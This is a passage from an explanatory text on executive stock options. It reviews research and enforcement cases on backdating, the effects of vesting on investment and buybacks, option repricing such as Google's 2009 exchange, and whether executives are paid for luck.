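Executives might have become more careful after Enron whatever the reporting rule, but that wouldn't explain why the pattern depended on the reporting delay. It is harder to rule out that companies that report at once may simply be more honest. If they avoid every kind of manipulation, the lack of a pattern among them is consistent with other companies timing news as well as backdating. But the sharp drop after August 2002 doesn't depend on who reported promptly, so the two comparisons together make a strong case that backdating caused most of the pattern.

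### How many grants and companies

In *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated or Manipulated?*, Heron and Lie (2009) estimated how common the practice was, using 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies between 1996 and 2005. For each grant, they subtracted the share's return in the 20 trading days before it from the return in the 20 days after.

If the grant date is honest, the difference should be negative about half the time. Assume that it is always positive when the date has been manipulated. About 43 percent of the differences were negative. Those must be half of the honest grants, so about 86 percent of grants were honest and 14 percent were manipulated. The exact estimate was 13.6 percent.

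Heron and Lie estimated that 23.0 percent of unscheduled at-the-money grants were manipulated before the two-day reporting rule and 10.0 percent after it. After the rule, the estimate was 7.0 percent for grants reported on time and 19.9 percent for late ones. They also estimated that 29.2 percent of the companies, or about 2,270, had manipulated at least one grant to a top executive.

The method counts any grant that benefited from good timing, including spring-loaded grants and honest grants that a board made because the price had just fallen. Both seem to have been rare, since the estimate for grants reported within a day was only 0.3 percent. The method can also miss backdated grants. If the price rose steadily for two months and the company picked the day with the lowest price in the second month, the return before that day could be higher than the return after it, and the method would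 count the grant as honest. Heron and Lie also couldn't match the strike price to a market price for 38 percent of the grants, so they may have tested the wrong day. They thought their estimate was more likely too low than too high.

### From statistics to named companies

In November 2004 the SEC began asking the software company Mercury Interactive about its options, and investigators found 49 backdated grants. When this became public a year later, most commentators thought only a handful of companies were involved. On 18 March 2006 the Wall Street Journal published "The Perfect Payday", the first of a series that drew on Lie's research and named companies whose executives had received options on suspiciously good dates.

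One well-timed grant could be luck, but a series of them is hard to explain that way. According to *The Implications Of Granting Backdated Options* (Owers, 2008), William McGuire, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealth, received 12 grants between 1994 and 2002, each dated just before a rise in the share price. On three of those dates, the shares closed at their lowest price of the year. If the company had chosen all 12 dates at random, the chance of at least three such lows would be about 1 in 75,000, so a case like this would rarely occur by chance even among thousands of companies.

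By November 2006 more than 170 companies were under investigation. Owers found that companies lost an average of about 11 percent of their market value around the time news of an investigation came out, far more than the hidden pay alone would usually justify. Investors may have been reacting to what the backdating suggested about management, or to the expected cost of correcting it. Mercury spent more than $70 million on its investigation in nine months.

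In December 2007 McGuire, UnitedHealth's former chief executive and chairman, agreed to a $468 million settlement, according to the SEC's *Former UnitedHealth Group CEO/Chairman Settles Stock Options Backdating Case for $468 Million* (2007). He was to return about $448 million of that to the company in bonuses, share profits and unexercised options, according to the SEC's *UnitedHealth Group Inc. and David J. Lubben*. He also paid a $7 million penalty and accepted a ten-year ban from running a public company. The settlement was the first time the SEC had used the Sarbanes–Oxley Act to recover pay from an individual. McGuire neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing.

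Gregory Reyes, who had run the data-storage company Brocade, was the first person to stand trial in a Justice Department backdating case. A jury convicted him in August 2007. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 2009 because of prosecutorial misconduct, and a second jury convicted him in 2010. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Brocade had to restate its accounts for 1999–2004, adding $723 million in stock-based pay expenses.

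Kobi Alexander, the chief executive of the telecoms software company Comverse, left the United States after prosecutors charged him, and police arrested him in Namibia. Owers describes attempts to mislead the auditors and to alter computer records that would have revealed a secret fund of options, initially under the name "I.M. Fanton". Alexander returned in 2016, pleaded guilty to securities fraud and received a 30-month prison sentence.

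The SEC alleged that Apple dated a grant of options to Steve Jobs 19 October 2001, although it was made in December, and that the company backdated another grant to its senior executives. The SEC did not charge Apple or Jobs. The former finance chief, Fred Anderson, settled for about $3.6 million, including a $150,000 penalty, and the former general counsel, Nancy Heinen, settled for $2.2 million.

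Most companies that backdated probably faced no charges. By November 2007 the SEC had taken action against seven companies and 26 former executives, Bickley and Shorter reported, and the Justice Department had brought at least ten criminal cases. Heron and Lie's estimate implies that a couple of thousand companies backdated. Much of the gap exists because it is harder to prove that a particular person cheated than to show that many companies must have.

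### Moving the news instead of the date

In September 2006 Lie told the Senate banking committee that once backdating stopped, executives might find other ways to get a low strike price. *Testimony of Erik Lie* (2006) lists granting options just before good news (spring-loading), waiting to grant them until bad news is out, and changing when news is released.

It isn't clear that spring-loading, which means granting options before good news, is illegal. An insider who buys shares before good news takes advantage of a seller who doesn't know about it. But a board that spring-loads options usually knows as much as the executive, so some lawyers say that nobody is deceived. Others say that the shareholders are, since they bear the cost and didn't know.

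Even when grant dates are fixed in advance, an executive who knows the date can still try to lower the share price on that day. Aboody and Kasznik (2000), in *CEO Stock Option Awards and the Timing of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures*, studied 2,039 scheduled awards at 572 companies between 1992 and 1996. They argued that chief executives brought bad news forward and held good news back until after the award. Share prices rose almost 2 percent more than expected in the 30 days after the award.

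Lie doubted part of this because Aboody and Kasznik counted an award as scheduled if it fell within a week of the previous year's date, so a company could still have picked the exact day in hindsight. When Lie narrowed the window to one day, the market-driven part of the pattern, which was his evidence for backdating, disappeared. Heron and Lie also found little share price movement around grants scheduled this tightly up to 2004.

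However, Daines, McQueen and Schonlau (2018), in *Right on Schedule*, found that share prices fell abnormally before scheduled grants and rose abnormally after them. The pattern depended on how much the chief executive stood to gain and how easily she could influence the price. They traced it partly to changes in what companies disclosed and when. These results would fit with Heron and Lie's if executives began managing the news only after companies started scheduling grants in advance, though other changes in those years could also be responsible.

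The two-day rule worked because it required public disclosure almost as soon as a grant was decided, which left little time to falsify the date. Where executives ignored the deadline, much of the old pattern remained. But the rule left the incentive to cheat in place, because the strike price of a ten-year option still depended on a single day's price. Managing the news to lower that price may do more harm than backdating, which changes only the company's records, because investors who trade in the meantime get a misleading price. An average price over several months, like the one in Tesla's market-value targets, would be harder to influence.

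Regulators have relied on disclosure instead. The SEC adopted the current rule, Item 402(x), in December 2022 (The Advisors' Blog, *SEC Approves New Disclosure Requirements for Option Grants*, 2022). Companies must explain how they decide when to grant options, whether they take undisclosed news into account and whether they have timed the release of news to affect the value of executives' pay (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). This applies even if they made no grants near an announcement (Holland & Knight, 2025).

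Companies must also list each option grant made to a top executive between four business days before and one business day after a quarterly or annual report or other important news. Companies whose financial year follows the calendar had to include the first lists in their 2025 proxy statements, the documents sent to shareholders before the annual meeting (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2024). The rule doesn't prohibit any grant, and a company that grants options five business days before good news doesn't have to list them. It also covers only options and similar awards, which now make up a small part of chief executives' pay.

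Since 2006, companies have had to publish a table of awards that shows the grant date, the date the board acted, if different, and the market price, if it was above the strike price. The SEC has proposed dropping this table for many public companies (Davis Polk, *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies*). On 26 August 2026, it sent the White House a further draft to cut back pay disclosure (Ho, 2026, *SEC nears proposal to scale back executive compensation disclosures*). Companies without the table would still have to report grants within two business days, but shareholders would lose a simple way to check whether the board really acted on the date it gave.

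## What do executives do when their equity is about to vest?

Once an executive has her options, she wants a high share price on the day she sells. That day may be years away, but she knows roughly when it will come from the vesting date, so she has time to prepare.

### Why the date of sale matters

Even if an option lasts ten years, an executive who exercises it when it vests next month and sells the shares at once has no financial reason to care what they are worth the month after. She therefore has the same reason to favour today's share price as the managers in Stein's model.

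Suppose a chief executive holds 100,000 shares and could postpone a research project. Postponing it would increase this quarter's profit and raise the share price by $2, but would leave the price $1 lower in later years. If she is about to sell 10,000 shares, postponing gains her $20,000 on those and costs her $90,000 on the rest. If she is about to sell 50,000, she gains $100,000 and loses $50,000. With these numbers, she gains overall by postponing if she sells more than a third of her shares.

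Her delta is the same in both cases because it counts all 100,000 shares. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) suggested in *Equity Vesting and Investment* that this may be one reason earlier studies of equity pay and earnings management disagreed.

An executive's share sales are a poor measure of how much she planned to sell. If she learns that a new product is failing, she may sell shares and also cut spending on the product, though neither decision caused the other. She may also sell because she suddenly needs cash, which she couldn't have planned for when she set the budget. Vesting dates largely avoid both problems because boards usually fix them when they make the grant, often several years earlier, and the executive knows them in advance.

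An executive doesn't have to sell when her shares vest, but she often has good reason to. She may want to diversify, and restricted stock is usually taxed when it vests. Many companies also require executives to hold a minimum amount of stock and count only vested shares towards it, so when more shares vest, she is free to sell some.

### Slower growth in investment

Edmans and colleagues used pay data for 2006 to 2010, when American companies had begun to disclose each executive's awards separately. The filings showed how much vested over a year but not in which quarter, so they inferred the quarter from other details, such as expiry dates. In June 2008, for example, James McCann, the chief executive of the flower seller 1-800-Flowers.com, had 20,000 unvested options that expired on 2 December 2014. A year later, 10,000 of them were still unvested. Options usually vest and expire on anniversaries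 of the grant, so the other 10,000 must have vested in the last quarter of 2008. Edmans and colleagues then converted options into the number of shares whose value would change by the same amount when the share price moved.

Edmans and colleagues tested whether a company's investment grew more slowly in quarters when more of its chief executive's equity vested. Their sample has 26,724 company-quarters, and no equity vested in 62 percent of them. They compared each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies can't explain the result. They also controlled for the company's growth prospects and finances and for the rest of the executive's pay.

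When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, growth in research and development (R&D) plus net capital spending was lower by an annualized 0.2 percent of total assets. That is 11 percent of the average ratio of investment to assets, or about $1.8 million a year at the median company. Chief executives also sold about $140,000 more equity in the same quarter, 16 percent above the average.

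The link was weaker for the level of investment than for its growth. For the level, it was negative on all five measures but significant at 5 percent on only one. Edmans and colleagues thought this was because a company can slow investment growth by hiring fewer new researchers, whereas cutting the level may mean laying people off.

Investment growth partly recovered over the next three quarters, which suggests that executives had postponed worthwhile projects. Slower investment could still help shareholders if chief executives tend to spend too much and caring about today's share price makes them more careful. But an executive who was cutting waste would probably do it elsewhere too, and Edmans and colleagues found no change in production costs or operating expenses relative to sales. The slowdown was greater at companies with fewer large shareholders, who have more reason than small investors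 to look beyond one good quarter.

Boards might also schedule vesting for quarters when they expect few good projects. But they would have to forecast individual quarters years ahead, and the result held when Edmans and colleagues counted only grants at least two years old. The evidence favours short-termism, but only indirectly, because nobody could observe whether a particular project was worth doing.

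### Letting investors know in time

Cutting investment raises the quarter's profit, but the company doesn't report that profit until the quarter is over. An executive who sells before then gains only if investors already expect good results. Edmans and colleagues found that analysts raised their profit forecasts more in quarters when more equity vested. Companies also issued positive guidance (public statements that lead investors to expect better results) more often in those quarters, but not negative guidance.

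Positive guidance raised the share price by 2.5 percent on average. Chief executives sold an average of about $958,000 of equity in the next 20 trading days, so the guidance earned them about $24,000. This is a small sum for a chief executive, though after adjusting for inflation it is similar to Yermack's estimate of the typical gain from well-timed option grants in the early 1990s. The figure also excludes any gains from reaching investors in other ways, such as interviews.

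If an executive raises expectations too far, the company will miss them. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity added 4 percentage points to the chance of beating analysts' forecasts by a cent or less, which averaged 11.1 percent. It didn't raise the chance of beating them by more than a cent. As with bonus targets, many companies narrowly beat the forecasts, though here the executives had helped to set them.

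### When companies let options vest early

Another test comes from companies that let options from earlier grants vest early to avoid expensing them under an accounting rule. Ladika and Sautner studied 723 of these companies in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (2020). The chief executives' incentives from unvested equity fell by 78 percent, the largest drop at these companies in ten years.

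The companies that chose to do this may have differed from others, so Ladika and Sautner used the fact that the rule reached companies at different times. It applied from each company's first financial year starting after 15 June 2005. A company whose year ended in June had to comply from July 2005, while one whose year ended in May could wait until June 2006. Most companies had chosen their year-end long before, for reasons unrelated to investment in 2005. If early vesting caused investment cuts, companies with the earlier deadline should have cut first.

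Early vesting of stock options reduced total investment by $14 million at the median company that used it. These companies then reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose for a while. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65 percent more options and sold most of the shares.

An earlier draft by Ladika and Sautner, from 2014, put the cut at $3 million, but that figure covered only capital spending, measured against the industry average. They found no difference in investment between the two groups in the years before the rule. The cuts occurred only at companies that faced little competition, and mostly at those that few analysts followed. Companies that let options vest early also underperformed the market by about 14 percent over the two years after 2005, after adjusting for risk. This suggests that shareholders lost, but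 the event happened only once, so something else that affected these companies in those years could be responsible.

Early vesting also let executives leave without giving up as much equity. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, found that the voluntary departure rate of chief executives rose from 6 to 19 percent as a result. Some of the investment cuts could therefore come from executives who were about to leave, or from successors who wanted to review projects before paying for them.

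### Good news in vesting months

Executives can also raise the share price by choosing when to release news. *Strategic news releases in equity vesting months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) used vesting schedules to predict the months when chief executives would sell shares. In those months, companies released 20 percent more discretionary news, meaning news whose timing they could choose, and all of the increase was in positive news. They released less in the months just before and after, so part of the increase was news they had moved.

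The news raised the share price temporarily and made the shares easier to trade, and the chief executives sold soon afterwards. Moving an announcement by a few weeks costs a company less than postponing research, but investors who buy at the temporarily higher price lose money.

This is the opposite of holding back good news before an option grant. An executive may have both incentives at once, because companies that make new grants on the same date every year often have earlier grants vesting on that date too.

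### Buybacks and acquisitions

The evidence on investment and news does not directly measure whether executives damaged the company's long-run value. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2018) tests this using two kinds of decision that investors can judge by later returns.

One is a buyback, a company's purchase of its own shares. Investors often take it to mean that managers think the shares are cheap, so the price tends to rise. If a company buys shares at $50 and they are worth $40 two years later, although the market hasn't fallen, the shareholders who kept theirs have overpaid, whatever caused the drop. The other is an acquisition, which has a clear announcement date and can be large enough to explain much of a company's later returns.

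The study covered 2006 to 2015. In an average quarter, 37.5 percent of companies bought back shares and 15.8 percent announced an acquisition. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity raised the chance of a buyback by 1.2 percentage points and the chance of an acquisition announcement by 0.6 points. The table shows how much the same increase changed the shares' annualized return relative to the market.

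| Period | After buybacks | After acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Two quarters around the event | +0.61% | +1.47% |
| First year after | −1.11% | −0.79% |
| Second year | −0.75% | −0.37% (not significant) |
| Third year | not significant | −0.73% |
| Fourth year | not significant | −0.62% |

More vesting equity was also associated with larger write-downs of goodwill, the part of an acquisition's price that exceeds the value of the target's identifiable assets. This suggests that some executives overpaid for acquisitions. Chief executives sold twice as much equity in the two days after announcing a buyback as in the two days before, which would be surprising if they thought the shares were undervalued.

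Bazaarvoice, a software company, bought its closest competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012, and its share price rose above $20. Bazaarvoice's officers and directors sold $90 million of shares. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice sued to undo the deal on competition grounds, and the share price later fell below $7. Executives had written internally that the deal's aim was the "elimination of our primary competitor". They probably knew a lawsuit was likely, although analysts hadn't mentioned the risk.

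Shares that look expensive often do badly later, and a high share price makes vesting equity worth more, so some of the pattern in the table could arise without any short-termism. But the buyback results held when Edmans and colleagues controlled for recent returns and the ratio of market to book value. The published version (2022) reports losses over two to three years after buybacks and four years after acquisitions, but its abstract doesn't mention the short-run gains.

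### The company calendar

Buybacks and vesting could coincide even if neither affected the other, which is a serious challenge to the buyback result. Most companies stop executives from trading in the weeks before earnings announcements, and many also suspend buybacks then. *Equity-based compensation and the timing of share repurchases* (Dittmann, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that buybacks rose by 42 percent on average from the first month of a financial quarter to the second, when companies usually announce their earnings. Boards also tend to grant equity in the ten days after an announcement, so the equity vests at the same point in later years.

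Dittmann and colleagues studied 251,642 company-months from 2006 to 2019 and at first found the same link between vesting and buybacks. It disappeared when they controlled for the month of the financial year and the number of days on which trading was restricted. Companies were less likely to buy back shares when the chief executive was selling. The link was also strongest at companies with strong governance or close outside monitoring, where a chief executive would have the least freedom to time buybacks for her own benefit.

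Dittmann and colleagues also disputed the long-run losses. Companies paid less than the market price for shares in buybacks that coincided with vesting or sales, and positive abnormal returns followed. When the chief executive sold shares during the first year of a buyback programme, the stock did better over the next four years than after an average programme. Moore (2023) also found that vesting and buybacks went together but, by their account, found no long-run harm to shareholders.

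The challenge is strongest for studies that compare individual months. Edmans, Fang and Huang compared whole quarters, and a quarter normally contains one earnings announcement whether or not equity vests in it. The calendar could still matter if trading restrictions last longer in some quarters than others. So it is uncertain whether vesting causes buybacks, and the claim that those buybacks hurt shareholders is even weaker. Dittmann and colleagues didn't test acquisitions, so their challenge doesn't affect that evidence, though it hasn't had a comparable independent check. The calendar may also explain some of the extra news in vesting months, but it doesn't easily explain why only positive news increased.

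Executives can also sell through prearranged plans under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, which let them commit to future sales before they know what news is coming. Edmans, Fang and Huang noted in a 2019 draft that such plans are another way to predict sales. But executives choose when to adopt a plan and its sale dates, so vesting schedules set by a board years earlier are probably the cleaner test.

### Would longer vesting help?

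Most of these effects are modest. The average chief executive in the investment study had about $785,000 of equity vesting in a quarter and another $5.7 million that would vest later, which limits how much she could damage the company and still come out ahead. But companies cut investment more after early vesting, when many executives could sell most of their options at once.

In 2018 the UK's Corporate Governance Code raised the minimum vesting period for executives' shares from three years to five. Some evidence supports rewarding executives over longer periods. Flammer and Bansal's *Does a long-term orientation create value?* studied shareholder votes on proposals for more long-term executive pay. Share prices rose at companies that adopted the proposals, and operating profits increased after two years. The proposals covered several kinds of long-term pay, so the gains can't be attributed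 to vesting periods alone.

Longer vesting has drawbacks too. It exposes executives to more risks that they can't control, and they may want higher pay in return. It can even encourage short-termism, according to the model in Laux (2011), *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*. A chief executive who loses her unvested options if the board replaces her has more to lose when they take longer to vest, so she may favour projects that produce good results quickly and help her keep her job until then.

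## What happens when the share price falls and options become worthless?

Longer vesting also leaves more time for the share price to fall below the strike price before an executive can exercise her options. The board can then wait for the price to recover or grant extra options at the lower price. It can also reprice the old options by lowering their strike price, usually to the current share price, or replace them with new options or shares.

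### Who pays for a lower strike price

Suppose an executive's options have a strike price of $100 and the share price falls to $50. The board lowers the strike price to $50, and the share price recovers to $80. The executive gains $30 a share, when she would have gained nothing without the repricing. A shareholder who bought at $100 on the day of the grant is still down $20 a share.

Even at $50, the old options still had some value, because the share might have climbed above $100 before they expired. With five years until exercise and the same volatility and interest rate as before, the Black–Scholes formula values an option at about $5.60 with a strike price of $100 and about $17 with a strike price of $50. Repricing 1,000 options therefore gives her about $11,400 at the shareholders' expense.

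The board could avoid the gift by giving her one new option for every three old ones, known as a value-for-value exchange, but this doesn't restore her incentives. When the share price rises by a dollar, an old option gains about 34 cents and a new one about 74 cents. A one-for-one repricing therefore more than doubles her incentive to raise the share price. A three-for-one exchange reduces it, because she gains only about 25 cents for each old option she gave up. In this example, the stronger incentive comes entirely from the gift.

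### Better incentives afterwards, worse ones before

Once the share price has halved, an executive whose strike price is still $100 gains little from getting it back to $80. She may also leave for a company that will grant her options at today's price. Saly (1991), in *The effect of major stock downturns on executive stock option contracts*, modelled a market crash that everyone can see and that happens before the manager decides how hard to work. In this case, the owners do best to renegotiate, and the new contract is again a salary plus options, but with a lower strike price. Writing a rule for crashes into the original contract would help if the manager committed to stay. If she can leave at any time, the owners may do better to omit such a rare event from the contract and renegotiate if it happens.

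Saly also found that option grants were significantly larger in 1987 and 1988 than in the two years before, which is consistent with boards responding to the crash of October 1987. This is weak evidence of renegotiation, though, because a board that aims to keep the dollar value of its grants constant also grants more options when the share price is lower.

The drawback is that an executive who expects a reset has less to lose from a fall. Suppose she can work hard or coast in each of two years, and working hard is as unpleasant to her as losing $4 per option. In the first year the share goes from $100 to either $130 or $50. The chance of $130 is 60 percent if she works hard and 40 percent if she coasts. If the share reaches $130, she exercises and the example ends. If it falls to $50, it either recovers to $80 in the second year or stays at $50, and the chance of recovery is again 60 percent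 if she works hard that year and 40 percent if she coasts.

| Strike price after a fall | What hard work gains her in year 1 | What it gains her after a fall | Average final share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (no reset) | $6.00 | $0 | $102.80 |
| $50 (full reset) | $3.20 | $6.00 | $92.80 |
| $58 (partial reset) | $4.16 | $4.40 | $105.20 |

She works hard only when it gains her more than $4 per option. Without a reset, she works hard in the first year but gives up if the share price falls. With a full reset, she does not work hard in the first year, because a fall no longer costs her much. A partial reset, which lowers the strike price only to $58, makes hard work worthwhile in both years. If she needed a gain of less than $3 per option to work hard, a full reset would also make hard work worthwhile in both years.

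In *On The Optimality of Resetting Executive Stock Options*, Acharya, John and Sundaram (1999) similarly found that expecting a reset usually weakens the manager's incentives at the start, but that some resetting is almost always best for the company. The advantage is smaller if the manager can influence the decision, if the company can replace her cheaply, or if the market or industry drives more of the share price. In an earlier version, *Contract Renegotiation and the Optimality of resetting Executive Stock Options*, they found that if the board can choose any contract, resetting can't help shareholders and may hurt them. The case for resetting therefore depends on boards using simple contracts, as most do when they grant at-the-money options.

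### Which companies repriced

*Altering the Terms of Executive Stock Options* (Brenner, Sundaram and Yermack, 1998) studied 396 executives whose companies changed the terms of their options between 1992 and 1995. Most companies reset the strike price to the market price, typically cutting it by about 40 percent. The cut was at least 50 percent in more than a third of cases, according to InvestmentNews' *Repricing Underwater Stock Options Seen as Reward for Misguiding Ship*. Slightly less than half of the options also received a later expiry date, usually ten years away.

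Brenner and colleagues found that repricing was associated with poor company performance, even after adjusting for industry performance. Chance, Kumar and Todd (2000), in *The 'repricing' of executive stock options*, found that it followed about a year of company-specific trouble in which the average company lost a quarter of its value. Both findings count against the common defense of repricing, that executives shouldn't suffer for a falling market. Boards didn't cut other pay to offset the repricing, and many repriced more than once.

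Chance and colleagues also found that most of the options would have been at the money again within two years without repricing. This suggests that many boards could have waited, though they couldn't have known which share prices would recover, and good managers might have left in the meantime.

It is less clear whether repricing shows that executives control their boards. *An examination of executive stock option repricing* (Carter and Lynch, 2001) compared companies that repriced in 1998 with companies that had underwater options and didn't reprice. Young technology companies and those with options further underwater were more likely to reprice, but the study found no link between repricing and signs that managers were putting their own interests first. But *Sink or Swim?*, also by Carter and Lynch, found that companies with weaker governance were more likely to reprice in 2000. It estimated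 that 81 percent of companies with underwater options did something about them, mainly to restore incentives and keep executives.

Repricing seems to help keep ordinary staff but not executives. Carter and Lynch compared 74 companies that repriced in 1998 with 25 that had underwater options and did not, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Does Repricing Stock Options Work?* NCEO's *Repricing Options Cuts Broad Employee Turnover, But Not for Executives* (2003) reported that repricing staff options reduced turnover by about 9 percent from what they would have expected, while repricing executives' options made no difference. With only 25 companies for comparison, a modest effect on executives would have been hard to detect.

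Executives also gain if the board reprices on a day when the share price is unusually low. Callaghan, Saly and Subramaniam (2004) found that companies tended to reprice before good news or after bad news, a pattern similar to the timing of ordinary option grants. Since these repricings took place before the two-day reporting rule of 2002, some companies may have picked the date in hindsight.

### Accounting charges and shareholder votes

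Under the old accounting method, repricing an option to the market price created no expense, just like granting a new one. In August 1998 FASB provisionally decided to change this. FW Cook's *FASB Proposes Charge to Earnings for Repriced Stock Options* (1998) explains that a company would have to record any later rise above the new strike price as an expense. In its example, a recovery from $50 to $80 would create an expense of $30 per option, or $30 million for a million options. If the share price then fell, the company could reverse some of the expense.

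On 4 December 1998 FASB announced that the rule would cover repricings after 15 December. Carter and Lynch (2003), in *The consequences of the FASB's 1998 proposal*, found that repricing increased during those 12 days and decreased afterwards. Growing companies and those with profits near zero were more likely to reprice before the deadline. Companies that had repriced recently were less likely to, which Carter and Lynch took as a sign that these companies were worried about their reputation.

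Companies could avoid the rule by cancelling the old options and waiting at least six months before granting new ones, as NCEO's *FASB Proposes Option Accounting Rules* pointed out. By 2001 this was known as the "six-and-one" method, according to Treasury & Risk (2001). The wait gave executives a new reason to want the share price to stay low until the new grant. If the price recovers from $50 to $80 during the six months, the new strike price is $80 and the executive gains nothing from the recovery. If it recovers just after the new grant, she gains $30 per share.

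FAS 123R removed the accounting reason for the wait. A company that changes its options now records any increase in their fair value as an expense. That increase is about $11.40 per option in the one-for-one example and close to zero in a three-for-one exchange.

In June 2003, the SEC approved stock exchange rules that require a shareholder vote on repricings (SEC, *New Rules Require Shareholder Approval of Equity Compensation*, 2003). The New York Stock Exchange counts cancelling an underwater option in return for another option or shares as repricing, unless it is part of a merger or similar deal (LexisNexis, *The NYSE's Complex Shareholder Approval Rules*). The exchange also treats a pay plan that doesn't mention repricing as prohibiting it. A company can therefore avoid a separate vote if shareholders have already approved a plan that expressly allows repricing.

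### Google's exchange in 2009

In January 2009 Google announced that about 85 percent of its employees held at least some underwater options (Google, 2009). It offered to swap each one for a new option exercisable at the current share price, which would vest 12 months later than the old one. According to the announcement, the board had approved the offer. The chief executive, Eric Schmidt, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held no options.

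Google employees exchanged about 93 percent of the underwater options, according to MediaPost's *Google Employees Exchange 93% Of 'Underwater' Stock Options* (2009). Google's *Form 10-Q* (2009) reported a total of about 7.6 million options and a new strike price of $308.57, and estimated the charge at $360 million. The old strike price averaged around $521.

Google set the new price just before the stock market hit bottom. By December the shares were near $590, according to *Google's stock-option reset coup* (Jamaica Observer, 2009), so each new option was worth about $280 if exercised. An average old option would have been worth about $70, so the exchange had added roughly $1.6 billion to employees' gains, more than four times the charge. The charge may still have been a reasonable estimate, because the share price could have stayed low and left the new options worthless.

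Fortune's *Google the good in Q4* (2009) called Google's repricing plan a transfer of wealth from shareholders to employees, who had little control over the share price and few other places to work during a recession. Employees' limited control over the share price is a good argument against repricing their options to restore effort. The shortage of other jobs is a weaker argument against repricing to retain them, because the plan's extra year of vesting also applied after the job market recovered.

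Other companies offered less generous terms. At about the same time, Starbucks proposed an exchange that gave employees fewer new options than they handed in, excluded executive officers and required a shareholder vote, according to NASPP (2009), a trade body for people who run share plans.

### Does the prospect of a reset encourage gambles?

Large companies now grant fewer options, so they have fewer to reprice. But performance-vesting shares can also become worthless when the company can no longer meet the target, and a board that lowers the target partway through the performance period creates much the same incentives as one that reprices options.

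The executive whose strike price falls from $100 to $50 gains $30 per option when the share price drops to $50 and recovers to $80. If she had raised the share price steadily from $100 to $125, she would have gained only $25.

Now suppose she cares only about her average payoff and can choose between a safe plan that takes the share to $120 and a gamble that takes it to $130 or $50 with equal chances. Without a reset, the safe plan pays her $20 per option and the gamble pays $15 on average, so she chooses the safe plan. Suppose instead that the board will lower the strike price to $50 after a fall, and that the share is then equally likely to go to $80 or $20. The reset options would pay $15 on average after a fall, which raises the gamble's average payoff to $22.50, so she takes the gamble. The average share price is then $90, compared with $120 under the safe plan.

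The gamble beats the safe plan only if the chance of a reset after a fall is above two-thirds. A three-for-one exchange would make the gamble worth $17.50, so she would choose the safe plan. She would also be more careful if she was likely to lose her job after a fall. Brenner and colleagues found that the possibility of a reset added little to an option's value on the day of the grant, which suggests that most executives in the 1990s couldn't count on one. An executive with a compliant board might have been more confident. Once the price has fallen, a lower strike price may make an executive more cautious, since she again has something to lose.

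Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic Incentive Accounts*, proposed a way to restore incentives after the share price falls without rewarding the chief executive for the fall. The company puts her pay into an account that holds shares and cash, and adjusts the mix as the share price changes. Suppose the account holds $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in cash, and the share price halves. The account is now worth $70,000, with $30,000 in shares. To bring the shares back to 60 percent, the company uses $12,000 of the cash to buy more. She has still lost $30,000, but she will now gain more if the price recovers than she would have without the extra shares.

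## Are executives paid for luck?

An ordinary option pays executives for any rise in the share price, whatever caused it. Boards that lowered strike prices often argued that executives shouldn't suffer for a falling market, but by the same reasoning executives shouldn't profit from a rising one.

Suppose the stock market rises by 25 percent and a company's share price rises from $100 to $120. The company has done worse than the market, but an ordinary option with a strike price of $100 pays $20. An indexed option's strike price moves with the market, so it rises from $100 to $125 and the option pays nothing. If the market instead falls by 25 percent and the share price falls only to $90, the ordinary option pays nothing. The indexed option's strike price falls to $75, so the option pays $15.

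### The case for filtering out luck

The economist Bengt Holmström argued in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) that a measure is worth using in a pay contract only if it gives the owners information about what the manager did. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) he applied this to comparisons between managers. Other companies' results are useful because they help show how much luck the companies had in common. If they had none in common, the comparison only adds noise.

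*Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2001) uses a simple model in which a company's performance is a + δo + u. The term a is what the manager does, o is luck that the owners can observe, such as the oil price, δ is how strongly that luck affects the company, and u is everything else. The best contract pays a fixed sum plus a share of a + u, which is performance minus δo. The manager can't change the oil price, so paying her for it doesn't make her work harder, but it does make her pay less predictable, and a risk-averse manager wants higher average pay in return. If δo and u are uncorrelated and have the same variance, leaving luck in doubles the variance of her performance pay.

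Relative performance evaluation, which means paying for performance measured against the market or a peer group, is one way to filter out luck.

### Oil prices, exchange rates and industry returns

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether boards filter luck out of executive pay. They first predicted each company's performance using only a measure of luck, then estimated how pay responded to the predicted performance. If boards filtered out all luck, pay wouldn't respond to it.

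The first measure of luck was the price of crude oil. The price collapsed at the end of 1985, for example, because Saudi Arabia decided to produce more, which no American chief executive could have influenced. The pay data for this test covered 50 large American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. Tests on a wider group of 792 large companies between 1984 and 1991 used two other measures. One was exchange rates, weighted by the countries each industry's imports came from. A stronger dollar makes foreign goods cheaper and hurts American companies that compete with them. The other was the average performance of the rest of the company's industry.

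The table shows the estimated rise in a chief executive's total pay, including the value of new options.

| Source of luck | 1% more shareholder wealth, any cause | 1% more, from luck | 1 point higher accounting return, any cause | 1 point higher, from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price | 0.38% | 0.35% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Exchange rates | 0.31% | 0.57% | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Industry performance | 0.25% | 0.29% | 2.1% | 4.0% |

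Pay rose at least about as much for lucky gains as for gains in general. The estimates for luck are much less precise, and the 0.29 percent for industry performance can't be distinguished from zero. But the results were similar across three unrelated kinds of luck, which makes a coincidence unlikely. Salary and bonus also rose with luck, which matters because a board sets them afresh and could easily leave luck out, whereas fixed-number option plans pay for luck automatically.

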